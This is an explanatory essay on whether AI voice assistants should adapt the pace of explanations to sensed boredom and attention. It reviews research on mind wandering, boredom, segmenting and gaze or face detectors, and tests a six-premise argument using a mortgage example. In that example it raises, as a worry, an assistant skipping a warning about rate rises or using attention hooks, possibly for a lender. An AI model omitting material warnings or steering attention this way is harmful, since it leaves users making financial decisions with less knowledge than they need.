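# Should AI assistants pace their explanations by reading boredom and attention?

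## The proposal and the argument for it

Pacing an explanation means deciding how fast to go, how to divide the material, how much to repeat, how much detail to give and when to stop. People reading a printed article can control most of this themselves by skimming or turning back, but a speaker has to decide for the listener, and so do AI assistants that talk. Some researchers propose that these assistants decide partly by using a camera, microphone or wearable sensor to monitor the user. When the readings suggest that the user is bored or has stopped paying attention, the assistant would speed up, slow down, repeat a point or cut the explanation short. An assistant that works this way is attention-adaptive.

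Suppose someone choosing a home loan asks a voice assistant with a camera to explain fixed and adjustable mortgages. The interest rate on a fixed mortgage stays the same for an agreed term, while the rate on an adjustable one can change, often after an opening period at a lower rate, and the monthly payment changes with it. The assistant explains the fixed loan first. The user looks away in the third minute, just after the assistant has described the adjustable loan's attractive opening rate and just before it warns that payments can rise.

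The assistant could pause until the user looks back, ask whether to go on, shorten the rest, or repeat the last point. It could add a hook, a remark meant to catch attention ("most buyers get this next part wrong"). It could also skip the warning about rate rises, on the assumption that the user has heard enough. All of these can pass as pacing, which covers more than speed. A pause changes only the timing, but skipping the warning leaves the user knowing less when they sign the contract.

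### The loop

An attention-adaptive assistant repeatedly senses something about the user, infers a state from it, chooses a response, and observes the result, which feeds into the next round. Zhang (2025) gives a detailed plan for one in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*. The system uses an eye tracker and a headset that records EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. Every second, it reduces the latest five seconds of both recordings to nine or ten numbers. These include how long the eyes rest on one spot, how often they blink, and an "engagement index", β/(α + θ), which is the power of the faster brain rhythms (13 to 30 cycles a second) divided by the combined power of two slower bands.

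A detector, a trained model that estimates the user's state from signals like these, then picks one of five labels: high attention, stable attention, dropping attention, cognitive overload or distraction. Each label selects an instruction to the language model about its next reply. High attention leads to long, multi-step answers, and overload to short summaries and a suggestion to take a break. Zhang prescribes shorter paragraphs, quick questions and some humour for dropping attention, and a single message at a time for distraction, with pulsing icons and "curiosity hooks" such as "Did you know?" In the mortgage case, the user who glances away would therefore get a summary if the detector labelled the glance as overload, but a hook if it labelled it as distraction.

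Zhang planned to compare the system with an ordinary assistant, using twenty students. The plan describes the loop but doesn't yet show that it works. The last step also raises a problem, because after a hook the sensors can detect whether the user looked back, but measuring comprehension, meaning what the user can later recall, explain and apply, requires a test.

In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built a slower version of the loop and tested it on readers. Their glasses have cameras facing the wearer's eyes and another facing outward, and the software draws a red dot on the video where the wearer is looking. Every half second, a language model records the word or object under the dot. After the reader finishes the passage, the model checks this record for signs of difficulty, such as rereading. A voice assistant then offers help, asking the reader whether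 the model's guess is right before explaining anything. Danry and colleagues had first tried interrupting in real time, but pilot users found this frustrating even when the system had guessed their difficulty correctly, so Danry and colleagues moved the help to the end.

### Deliberate and inferred signals

Users can already control an assistant's pace without having their boredom or attention read. They can say "go faster", press pause, or interrupt with a question. ChatGPT's voice mode slows down on request (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*), and Google's voice assistant has settings for speed and tone (Android Authority, 2025, *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human*). Users send these signals deliberately, as instructions. An inferred signal is evidence of a user's state that the user did not deliberately send, such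 as gaze, facial expression, tone of voice, typing rhythm or brain activity. The same channel can carry both kinds of signal. A camera can pick up a hand deliberately held up to it or a hand rubbing a tired eye, which is usually not deliberate.

Danry and colleagues argue for using inferred signals instead of relying only on people to ask, because people do not always notice when their own understanding is breaking down and cannot always say what help they need. Someone who has misunderstood adjustable rates may feel comfortable and not know to ask for a slower explanation.

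As a middle course, the assistant could ask the user questions. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) divides good explaining into monitoring, or asking questions to check what the other person has understood, and scaffolding, or adjusting the amount of help to the answers. An attention-adaptive assistant replaces some of those questions with sensor readings. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026), a proposal for explanation systems that adjust as they go, notes that behaviour may give too little information for a reliable inference, while questions risk breaking the flow. It also proposes that the system end the session once it infers that the listener has understood, which would use inferred signals to shorten the user's time with the assistant.

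### How human speakers use a listener's attention

Much of the idea's appeal is that people already do this all the time. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for the purpose at hand. On this account, speakers look for positive evidence of understanding rather than just waiting for complaints. The evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", a fitting reply, or, most basic of all, continued attention. If a listener turns away or looks puzzled, the speaker has reason to think the listener is no longer following, and ordinarily responds to the problem.

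Speakers respond to inattention in ways much like the options in the mortgage case. Clark and Brennan cite Goodwin's observations of filmed conversations, in which some speakers begin a sentence, find that the listener is looking elsewhere, and start it over just as the listener turns back. Others pause midway and wait. Speakers also deliver hard material in instalments, stopping after each for a sign that the listener has taken it in. British directory-enquiry operators always split telephone numbers of seven or more digits into groups, and callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Speakers use some of these techniques to adapt to the listener's attention and others to get it, so hooks have a human precedent too.

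Clark and Brennan add that two people can set different standards for "understood". A father teaching a five-year-old a game may keep testing long after the child is satisfied. Someone who looks away from an explanation of a mortgage may have met their own standard and still understand far less than the decision requires.

Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, tested how much speakers depend on their listeners. In their first experiment, with 39 pairs of strangers, one person told the other about a close call. Some listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while they heard the story. Raters who could see only the narrator scored the storytelling on a five-point scale. Narrators averaged 3.10 with attentive listeners and 2.15 with listeners who were counting days, although other raters judged the plots equally promising.

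The narrators knew about the counting and might just have stopped trying. So in a second experiment, with 24 pairs, Bavelas and colleagues told some listeners to count the words beginning with *t*, without telling the narrators. At the end of their stories, the narrators with counting listeners rambled or broke off, spoke haltingly, or insisted that the danger had been real. Their endings averaged 2.25 faults out of a possible three, compared with 0.40 for narrators whose listeners were following the story.

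The *t*-counters looked at the narrator constantly and listened hard, but for letters rather than meaning. They almost stopped making responses that fit a particular moment in a story, such as wincing, gasping or supplying a word. These fell from 2.21 a minute to 0.08, while nods and murmurs continued at about 80% of the normal rate. A person can evidently gaze at a speaker and nod at the right moments without following the story.

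Bavelas and colleagues think the missing responses made the narrators falter, but they say they cannot establish this statistically from their data, because narrator and listener influence each other throughout. The speakers' expectations also matter. In *Anticipating distracted addressees*, another experiment with 39 pairs, speakers told jokes with more vivid detail to attentive listeners than to distracted ones, but only when they had expected an attentive listener.

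None of these scores measures what the listener learned. Bavelas and colleagues cite an older study that did measure this, by Kraut, Lewis and Swezey, in which speakers summarised a film and listeners understood it better when they could give feedback. That is closer to what the proposal needs, though those listeners could give any feedback they liked, including deliberate signals. A human narrator facing a blank listener also gets flustered, while a speech model does not, so feedback can improve the model's explanations only by providing information about what the listener needs.

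### What assistants on sale can do

By late 2026, most of the technology the proposal needs is commercially available. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents the voice models behind ChatGPT Voice, which can listen while speaking and murmur "mhmm" as the user talks. People in conversation both show attention and read it in each other. Murmuring "mhmm" shows the assistant's attention to the user, but doesn't involve reading the user's attention to the assistant.

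Google comes nearer with "affective dialog", a feature for developers building voice agents on its Gemini models. The *Live API capabilities guide* says the feature adapts the style of a reply to the user's expression and tone. According to *Configure Gemini capabilities*, the setting that turns it on is for an older model and doesn't apply to the current Gemini 3.8 Live, so it is hard to tell how far the newer model does the same. The service also accepts video, at no more than one frame a second. That might be enough to notice a user who has turned away for a while, but it would miss most blinks and quick eye movements; Zhang's planned eye tracker takes sixty readings a second. The *Gemini Live API overview* lists education, investment guidance and smart glasses among its suggested uses.

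Glasses that run Gemini and have a 12-megapixel camera went on pre-order on 12 November (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). They have no display, and their camera and microphones capture what the wearer sees and hears (Rojas, 2026, *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*). The outward-facing camera could show the assistant a mortgage brochure and that the wearer's head had turned away from it. It could not show the wearer's eyes, which is why Danry and colleagues used research glasses with extra cameras facing inward.

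A developer could probably build the whole loop from these parts, but as far as their published descriptions show, none of these products changes the pace of an explanation because the user seems bored or inattentive. Google's affective dialog comes closest, but Google describes it as adjusting style and tone.

### The argument in six premises

The case for building such an assistant anyway can be set out like this:

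1. The user's state shows what pace the user needs.
2. The inferred signals reveal that state.
3. Adjusting the pace to the state improves comprehension.
4. The system aims at comprehension and not at attention itself.
5. The influence leaves the user's judgement intact.
6. The user has agreed to it.

*Therefore*, the assistant should pace its explanations by reading the user's boredom and attention.

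In the mortgage case, premise 1 requires that being bored, being lost, and being deep in thought about monthly payments each call for a particular change in the explanation. Premise 2 requires that the camera can tell which of these states a glance away reflects, but detectors make mistakes. Premise 3 is about results, so only trials that test people afterwards can settle it. The assistant might read the user correctly and respond sensibly, yet leave them knowing no more about adjustable rates than a plain explanation would have.

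Premise 4 concerns what the designers built the system to achieve. In the third minute, an assistant tuned to help users understand their loans might produce the same hook as one tuned to keep them in the conversation, and nobody watching could tell the two apart. Premise 5 rules out influence that bypasses the user's judgement. The skipped warning is the obvious worry here, particularly if a lender runs the assistant. As for premise 6, a user who turned on the camera to show the assistant a document has not obviously agreed to have it study their face, and the law also limits the practice.

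How strong the evidence for each premise must be depends on what the assistant does with its guess. If it pauses for a user who was listening, the user loses a few seconds and can say "go on". If it asks, the user's answer replaces the guess. But if it wrongly skips the warning, the user may never find out that there was one. Someone could therefore accept the argument for pausing but reject it for cutting, given the same evidence about detectors.

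## Boredom, mind wandering and confusion: what each says about pace

Premise 1 holds that the user's state shows what pace the user needs. Even an assistant that read people perfectly would depend on this premise, because knowing that a listener is bored is useful only if boredom calls for a particular change in the explanation. Research on bored, distracted and puzzled learners mostly suggests that these states don't call for any one change.

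Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged by an activity but not being engaged. In *Boredom*, Pekrun and Goetz (2024) describe the typical case as an unpleasant feeling together with a drifting mind, an altered sense of time, a wish to get away, low bodily arousal, and a bored face, posture and voice. Boredom is therefore more than a lack of enjoyment, and someone can fail to enjoy an explanation without experiencing any of these.

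Mind wandering is a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts. *Mind wandering during reading* (D'Mello and Mills, 2021) reports that some researchers want to separate deliberate from unintended mind wandering, others doubt that the deliberate kind exists, and over 90% of studies count any thought unrelated to the task. The distinction matters for pace because someone who decides to plan dinner until the assistant gets past a familiar point has already judged the explanation too slow, while someone who drifts off without noticing hasn't made that judgement and may want to hear the last minute again.

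D'Mello and Mills prefer to sort thoughts by whether they help the reader understand the text. A reader who works out an unstated implication is still on task, even though their attention has left the words. Wondering how many pages remain is about the text but counts as off task.

A confused person has noticed that something does not make sense and has not yet resolved it, so they have usually been paying attention. Fatigue, a falling ability or willingness to keep up the effort, is easier to mistake for the other states. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis drawing on 68 research reports, found that people's minds wander more often the longer they work on a task. Late in a long session, a user may drift from an explanation that would have suited them at the start, and a break is then more likely to help than a faster or slower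 explanation.

### Looking and thinking

Learners can look at the screen while their minds wander, or look away to think about the lesson. Chandran, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Learners’ Complex Attentional States During Online Multimedia Learning*, measured how often each happens. They used an eye tracker, a webcam and a wearable camera to record 101 people taking an online physics lesson. About every two minutes, learners answered a prompt about whether they were zoning out. Afterwards, interviewers played back each moment when a learner had looked away for at least two seconds and asked what the learner had been doing and thinking about.

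Rebello, Munsell and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method with far more people. In *Mapping students’ self-reported cognitive load, situational engagement, and attentional-cognitive states*, they asked 896 students to estimate how they had divided their time during a lesson on the same topic.

| Where the learner looked and what they thought about | Chandran and colleagues: recordings, prompts and interviews | Rebello and colleagues: students' own estimates |
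|---|---|---|
| At the material, thinking about it | 75.8% | 62.4% |
| Away, thinking about it | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| At the material, thinking of something else | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| Away, thinking of something else | 2.2% | 9.7% |

In the laboratory, learners were thinking about the physics for about 90% of the time they spent looking away. The students' own estimates put it at a little over 60%. Some of this time went to note-taking and some to staring into space, which people commonly do when they search their memory or do sums in their heads. A borrower who glances away from a mortgage explanation may be doing the same. An assistant that treated every glance away as lost attention would mostly have interrupted learners who were thinking about the physics, when the best change of pace was to stop talking and wait.

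The laboratory learners knew that three devices were recording them, which probably kept them on task. The 2% figure for looking without thinking is probably also too low, because Chandran and colleagues counted only the 15 seconds before each prompt to which a learner answered yes, and learners answered yes to 23% of the prompts. Learners who looked without thinking had missed some of the lesson and needed it repeated, but their gaze gave little sign of that.

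### Two accounts of boredom

Pekrun and Goetz explain boredom with control-value theory, which traces emotions to how able a person feels to do an activity (control) and how much it appeals or matters to them (value). On this theory, boredom arises only when value is low and control is either very high, because the task offers no challenge, or very low, because the task is beyond the person. Someone who can't follow an explanation but cares a great deal about it should feel anxious or frustrated instead.

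Westgate and Wilson's *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018) explains boredom in terms of attention and meaning. People get bored when the demands of an activity don't match their mental resources, or when the activity serves no goal they value. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, trouble concentrating and lack of meaning each independently predicted boredom. So a listener who cares about the subject but can't follow the explanation can be bored on this account, though not, strictly, on the first account.

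Pekrun and Goetz allow that not understanding a lecture can lead to boredom, because the lecture becomes meaningless to the listener and so loses value. They also distinguish an activity's appeal from the importance of its results, and they predict that dull work with serious consequences will produce boredom mixed with other emotions. For example, a borrower could easily be bored by the loan terms while worrying about the loan.

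Both accounts therefore allow that people can be bored by material that is too easy or too hard. Material that is too easy calls for a faster explanation with less detail, while material that is too hard calls for a slower one with more. Listeners can also be bored because an explanation has no point for them, and changing the pace won't fix that. The assistant could instead explain why the material matters or end the explanation.

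If one kind of boredom were much more common than the other, a fixed response would usually be right. In schools, at least, speeding up seems to be the wrong default. Pekrun and Goetz report that students who feel less in control are typically more bored, and they suspect that schoolwork is now too demanding for the average student to be bored because it's too easy. Gifted students in ordinary classes are an exception. Adults who ask an assistant about something half familiar might be another, but we can't tell from these studies of students.

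Boredom from too much challenge is also more worrying than boredom from too little. In *Test Boredom*, Goetz, Bieleke and colleagues (2023) asked 208 pupils in one study and 1,612 in another about boredom during mathematics tests. Pupils who were bored because the test was too hard scored lower. Boredom from too little challenge was either unrelated to scores or associated with slightly higher ones. A detector that reported only "bored" would not distinguish pupils who were struggling from those who found the work too easy.

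Frustration would be more informative about pace than boredom. Westgate and Wilson had participants work on a simulated air-traffic-control task and rate how hard they found it. Boredom was highest among people who found the task too easy or too hard, while frustration rose steadily with difficulty. A frustrated listener probably needs a simpler explanation, but a bored one might need either a simpler or a more challenging one.

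### The same drift from opposite causes

Mind wandering can also increase with either easy or difficult material. In simple laboratory tasks, such as pressing a key for every symbol but one, people drift more when the task is easy, presumably because they have attention to spare. In reading, they seem to drift more when the text is difficult, a finding D'Mello and Mills trace to an experiment by Feng and colleagues. The experiment gave 80 undergraduates eight passages from a standard reading test, half of them rewritten with simpler sentences and more common words. Prompts during the reading asked whether the student's mind had wandered in the previous sentence. Students said yes to 42% of the prompts in the difficult versions and 36% in the easy ones, probably because readers who can't build a coherent picture of what a text describes have little to hold their attention.

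When students' minds wandered during a sentence in a difficult passage, they were clearly more likely to get the question about it wrong. Mind wandering made no reliable difference in easy passages, so a listener who drifts through one may not need anything repeated. Students also spent almost a second longer on a sentence when their minds had wandered, so a slow pace doesn't always indicate careful reading, even when readers set it themselves.

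Xu and Metcalfe's experiments with English–Spanish word pairs, which D'Mello and Mills also review, partly reconcile the two patterns. In the largest, 86 students studied 45 pairs, sorted into easy, medium and difficult by each student's own judgement, and periodically reported whether they were on task. On average, their minds wandered least on the medium pairs. When Xu and Metcalfe divided the students into three groups by test score, high scorers' minds wandered most on the easy pairs and low scorers' on the difficult ones. Only the middle group followed the average pattern, with more mind wandering on both easy and difficult pairs than on medium ones.

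Two of those students could have drifted at the same moment for opposite reasons, one needing harder pairs and the other easier ones. An assistant could have told them apart by their test scores, but not by measuring their attention, however accurately. Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands, though a weaker version survives: a user's state *together with what the user already knows* can show what pace the user needs. The assistant has to learn what the user knows from something other than the detector, most obviously the user's answers and questions.

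### What lost attention costs

The weaker version matters only if people learn less when their attention lapses. *Breaking out of the Lab*, by Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies of learning with technology that found a correlation of -0.24 between mind wandering and learning. On this scale, 0 means no relation and -1 means that more wandering always goes with proportionately less learning. *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022), a broader meta-analysis, found that students were off task about 30% of the time and that the correlation was -0.27. For reading alone, D'Mello and Mills calculated a correlation of -0.31.

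Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. For a correlation of -0.24, that share is about 6%. This is enough to care about, but most of the variation in how much people learn is related to other factors, such as what they knew beforehand.

Mind wandering may not cause all of the 6%, since people who are tired, uninterested or lost would both drift more and learn less. Xu and Metcalfe partly addressed this by comparing people with themselves. In their first experiment, students later recalled 34% of the unfamiliar pairs they had seen just before reporting that they were on task, and 22% of those they had seen just before reporting that they had drifted. In the second experiment, the figures were 36% and 19%. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to some students being better than others, although the pairs may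 also have differed, since people drift more on harder ones.

Boredom may do harm by a different route. Baker, D’Mello and colleagues (2011), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, tracked about 200 students through a tutor on computer literacy, a mathematics tutor and a puzzle game. To see which states last, they compared how often a state followed itself with how common it was overall:

L = (P(next | previous) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next))

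Here P(next) is the overall frequency of the state, and P(next | previous) is its frequency right after an observation of the same state. For boredom, L is 0 if someone who is bored now is no more likely than usual to be bored at the next observation, and 1 if they are certain to be. L was 0.13 in the computer-literacy tutor, 0.21 in the mathematics tutor and 0.26 in the puzzle game, and Baker and colleagues found boredom the most persistent state overall. They conclude that software should try to prevent boredom or respond to it quickly.

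This persistence is relative to how often a student is bored overall, though. If a student using the mathematics tutor is bored 10% of the time, an L of 0.21 means that a bored observation would be followed by another about 29% of the time. The observations were three minutes apart, so most of that student's spells of boredom would have ended, or at least been interrupted, by the next observation without anyone intervening.

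More worryingly, boredom made students in the mathematics tutor more likely to "game the system", which means guessing systematically or running through the hints to get an answer without learning the material. Frustration never led to gaming among the 39 students who felt it there, and confusion never did among the 121 who felt it. The puzzle game showed no reliable link between boredom and gaming, but only eight of its players were ever bored. Boredom appears to be a bigger problem for learning than frustration, even though frustration is the more obvious sign of distress.

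### Confusion and drifting that help

Confusion was the second most common state in Baker and colleagues' study, taking up 13% of the students' time, after concentration at 60%. The researchers connect brief confusion with learning. A learner who gets stuck and works out why has to explain the material to themselves, and often ends up understanding it better than someone who never got stuck. Prolonged confusion doesn't have this benefit, and students with little motivation or knowledge may escape it by avoiding the thinking. Later research on confusion and learning has given inconsistent results, perhaps because so much depends on whether the learner resolves the confusion.

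An assistant that simplified its explanation at the first sign of confusion would take away the work that makes brief confusion useful. It would do better to wait and help only if the confusion lasts. Baker and colleagues don't say how long to wait, and no single wait is likely to suit everyone, since a beginner might never solve a puzzle that an expert solves in seconds.

Some mind wandering may be harmless or even useful. Kane and colleagues (2017) studied students watching a video lecture and found that mind wandering in general predicted less learning, but off-task thoughts about lecture-related topics predicted more. *The Mind's Wanderlust*, a meta-analysis of 28 samples, separated thoughts unrelated to the task from stray thoughts that bear on it, such as wondering how much is left. Unrelated thoughts occurred 29% of the time and went with poorer learning, while stray thoughts about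 the task occurred 23% of the time and had no correlation with learning.

The material itself often triggers mind wandering. D'Mello and Mills describe research in which 44% of wandering thoughts had to do with memories or with the text or film the person was following. The word "water" in a science text might remind a reader of a beach near home. The same process lets a reader connect a new fact with an old one, so an assistant can't expect to remove the stray memories and keep the useful ones. *Distracted while learning* (Sigle, 2025) reports on a review of 134 studies and calls it short-sighted to view daydreaming in class merely as a distraction.

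Inattention is still associated with worse learning on average. But an assistant that tried to correct it every time would cut off some thoughts that the explanation was meant to provoke.

### What a change of pace does

Even if the assistant works out which change the user needs, some changes may help more than others, because pace covers several things that don't all work alike.

Splitting an explanation into segments is one of the best-supported ways to pace it. In 2001, Richard Mayer and Paul Chandler tested a short narrated animation about how lightning forms, split into 16 segments that students started by clicking a button. These students were later better at solving problems with what they had learned than students who watched the animation without breaks, but they remembered it no better. They had both breaks and control over how long the breaks lasted, so either could have produced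 the benefit. Rey and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 56 investigations found that segmenting led to small to medium gains in both recall and application, even when the system chose the length of the pauses. Learning also took longer with segments, so some of the improvement may come from extra time to think.

If scheduled pauses help people in general, an assistant can add them for everyone without watching anyone's face. That complicates the case for sensing boredom and attention, because the sensors would have to improve on an explanation that is already well divided, which is harder than improving on an uninterrupted one.

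Splitting a text into shorter sections may also reduce mind wandering. D'Mello and Mills describe experiments in which readers' minds wandered more when the same text appeared in longer sections, which they also rated as harder. The effect disappeared when each reader saw only one length, which suggests that people were partly reacting to the contrast. Section length is particularly relevant to voice assistants, because other experiments in the same review found more mind wandering when people listened to a text than when they read it.

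Dillon Murphy and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed students recorded lectures at different speeds and tested them straight afterwards and a week later. Playing the lectures at up to double speed did little harm to comprehension, and performance fell only beyond that. A listener who finds an explanation too easy could therefore save a good deal of time by speeding it up, though the faster lectures did not teach people more. Double speed may also work less well for a list of loan conditions than for a recorded undergraduate lecture.

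D'Mello and Mills report that people's minds wander more when they reread a text or rewatch a lecture, presumably because the second time takes less effort. Repetition is still the natural remedy for a lapse in attention, and repeating one missed sentence is probably safe. But an assistant that went back over the whole point after each lapse could cause more of them.

How much detail an explanation needs depends most on the listener. In the 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied trainees learning from diagrams of electrical circuits. Inexperienced trainees learned more when the diagrams had written explanations built into them, while more experienced ones learned more from the diagrams alone. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Beginners need the text to tell them what they are looking at, but people who already know still have to read it and match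 it against their own knowledge, which uses up attention and teaches them nothing.

Some of what helps beginners also helps experts. Rey and colleagues found that people with more prior knowledge gained more from segmenting, at least in what they remembered. A knowledgeable listener might want less detail and still benefit from the pauses between segments, so an assistant may need to adjust the two separately.

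### Letting users set the pace, or asking them

The simplest alternative to reading boredom and attention is to let users control the pace. Experiments on user control are fairly encouraging. In a 2007 study, Hasler, Kersten and Sweller taught primary school pupils about day and night with a narrated animation. Pupils who could stop it at any time, or who started each segment themselves, did better on the harder questions than pupils who watched it run through. The pupils with a stop button hardly used it, but perhaps knowing that they could stop made them check whether they needed to.

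People can also be good judges of what to study. When choosing word pairs, they tend to pick the easiest ones they have not yet learned and move on to harder ones as they improve. Xu and Metcalfe found that students' minds wandered less and that they learned more when studying these easiest unlearned pairs than when studying difficult ones. A user who says "skip that, I know it" tells the assistant that the material is already familiar, which it could not learn from a bored face alone.

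User controls such as a rewind button only help people who notice that they need them. People's minds can wander for some time before they realize it, and even then they may not act. Education Matters' *New research explores how mind wandering affects learning* quotes a researcher from a study of students learning from video, who observed that students "don’t typically adjust their learning process in response to mind wandering".

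Asking readers directly avoids part of this problem. When they are interrupted and asked whether they were thinking about the text, they can often recognise a lapse they hadn't noticed. D'Mello and Mills regard careful self-reports as still the most viable way to measure mind wandering, and developers usually train detectors to predict people's answers to these same prompts. A detector used to find out whether someone's mind has wandered is therefore a substitute for asking, with the advantage that it doesn't interrupt the reader.

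People don't always answer accurately. Readers report more mind wandering when asked whether their mind was on something else than when asked whether it was on the text. Someone who wants to be finished can also say "yes, got it" for much the same reason that the bored students in Baker and colleagues' study ran through the hints.

A question about the content is harder to evade, and the assistant learns more from the answer. Someone who looks bored is ready to move on if they can explain what happens to the payments on an adjustable mortgage when rates rise. If they can't, they need that part again, more slowly or in different words. The answer supplies what the weaker version of premise 1 was missing, with or without a camera.

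Questions take time, and asking one after every sentence would soon bore the listener. Inferred signals might still help the assistant decide when a question is worth the interruption.

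## Detecting attention: the signals and how often they mislead

Premise 2 is that the inferred signals reveal the user's state. No sensor measures boredom or attention directly, so a detector infers them from patterns it learned from recordings that researchers had labelled "bored" or "attentive".

| Signal | What the equipment measures | What the detector infers | Why the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
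| Gaze | Where the eyes point, how long they rest there, how far they jump | Whether the person is taking in the material | People can look without thinking and think without looking |
| Face and posture | Muscle movements, head angle, distance from the screen, fidgeting | Boredom, confusion, frustration | One expression can go with several states |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses | Interest, boredom, mind wandering | Listeners are mostly silent |
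| Typing and conversation logs | Gaps between keystrokes, response times, length and correctness of answers | Boredom, effort, understanding | A slow reply can mean careful thought or a ringing phone |
| Brain activity | Electrical rhythms at the scalp | Engagement or mental effort | Absorption and struggle can look alike |

### A gaze detector step by step

Guru is a tutoring program in which an animated character teaches high-school biology through spoken dialogue. Hutt and colleagues describe its mind-wandering detector, which uses an eye tracker that cost about $100 and sits just below the screen. It works in four steps:

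1. The tracker records the student's eye movements, and the detector takes the latest 30 seconds.
2. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them.
3. The detector calculates 57 features, such as the number of fixations, how long they last and how far the eyes jump. None of these depends on what is on the screen, so small errors in the tracker's aim matter less.
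4. A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several things depend on one another, turns the features into a probability that the student's mind is wandering.

The researchers trained the network on data from 135 students who used Guru in class and reported, when the program asked, whether their minds were wandering. They then ran the detector live with 39 new students. Sometimes the detector triggered the question, and at other times the question came at roughly random moments. The detector's weighted F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.33 by chance.

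F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of lapses the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for wandering and attentive moments, weighting each score by how common those moments are. Hutt and colleagues call a score of 0.51 moderate, and they designed Guru's responses to do little harm when the detector was wrong.

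Including attentive moments raises the weighted figure. In *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*, the 2019 study behind the detector, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues report a live F1 of 0.40 for mind wandering alone, against 0.24 by chance. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.40 would mean that six in ten alarms were wrong and the detector missed six in ten lapses. The detector had reached 0.59 on recorded data, and the researchers attribute the drop to how the live version handled gaps in the recording.

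Still, Guru's detector is more careful than a rule based on looking away. GazeTutor, an earlier tutor, treated five seconds without a valid gaze reading as inattention. Hutt and colleagues point out that this rule would misjudge a student who closed their eyes to concentrate on the tutor's voice.

### What eye movements give away

Decades of research do not appear to have found a clear sign of a wandering mind in the eyes. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, combined 16 datasets to look for one. They compared 11 measures, including blinks, reading time and fixation length, when readers were on task and when their minds had wandered.

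Only two of the 11 measures differed reliably. Readers whose minds had wandered skipped more words, a small effect (0.24), and looked at each word fewer times, a large one (0.90). These effect sizes express each difference relative to the ordinary spread of the measure. Blinks showed practically no difference, though several earlier studies had linked them to mind wandering.

The large effect is somewhat doubtful. It rests on four datasets whose results varied a great deal, and two of the four came from research in which experts had identified mind wandering from the eye-movement patterns themselves, so a difference in eye movements was to be expected. Some of the nine measures that showed no reliable difference may still be useful, since no measure had data from more than eight datasets. Detectors also combine many weak signs, so they beat chance even when no single sign is clear.

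Mézière and colleagues then examined the eye movements of 56 Finnish readers more closely. When readers' minds wandered, a word's length and rarity had less effect on whether they skipped it, and they were less likely to go back to a long word they had skipped. This makes sense because someone who isn't processing the words has no reason to treat hard ones differently. But an assistant that speaks its explanations can't use these signs, because the user isn't reading.

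An ordinary webcam can't follow a reader's eyes from word to word. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested a tracker made by their own company, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. Just after calibration, it misplaced their gaze by an average of 2.39 centimetres, which is several lines of ordinary text. The error was 3.18 centimetres on a harder check and 3.77 after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. WebGazer, the most widely used free alternative, had an error of 4.51 centimetres, compared with 2.18 for a comparable group using Chiasm. A webcam can therefore show roughly which part of a page someone is looking at, or that they have turned away.

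Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, give the broadest picture of how reliable such signals are. They trained 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets and tested them on people whose data was not used in training. For gaze and face video, the best model for each dataset had a precision between 35% and 61%.

Some of these models hardly detected anything. On a dataset of people reading at home in front of webcams, the best model caught 90% of lapses, but only 37% of its alarms were right. Readers' minds had wandered in about 38% of the moments in that dataset, so a moment the model flagged was no more likely to be a lapse than one picked at random. The model's F1 score was 0.53, while flagging every moment would have scored about 0.55.

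### Faces, voices and typing

Boredom is a feeling as well as a lapse of attention, so it might be easier to detect from the face. In *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016) used $30 webcams on school computers to record 137 students playing a physics game. Trained observers in the room noted each student's apparent state, and the researchers trained detectors to reproduce these judgements from facial movements and body motion.

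They scored the detectors by AUC. This is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment of, say, boredom than to a randomly chosen moment without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Boredom came last:

| State | AUC |
|---|---|
| Delight | 0.87 |
| Off-task behaviour | 0.82 |
| Engagement | 0.68 |
| Confusion | 0.65 |
| Frustration | 0.63 |
| Boredom | 0.61 |

The detectors did well when students smiled broadly or turned to chat, which are easy behaviors to see, but much less well on the states that matter most for pace. Bored students tended to move more, turn their heads from side to side and change their distance from the screen. In 34% of cases the software couldn't find the face because of poor lighting, a hand in the way or a sudden movement.

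Gaze seems to be a better guide to mind wandering than face video. When Hutt and colleagues compared the two in biology classrooms, gaze detected mind wandering better, and adding video to it helped only in limited circumstances.

Voice detectors use the rhythm, pitch and loudness of speech, but the user of a talking assistant spends most of an explanation listening. The user's tone when asking a question might suggest impatience, but in the mortgage case the user isn't speaking in the third minute.

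Typing rhythm has the same gap and seems to be a weak signal on its own. In 2013, Robert Bixler and Sidney D'Mello tried to tell boredom from engagement in 44 people writing essays. Their best results, 11% to 38% above guessing, came from combining typing data with questionnaires the writers filled in about the task and themselves.

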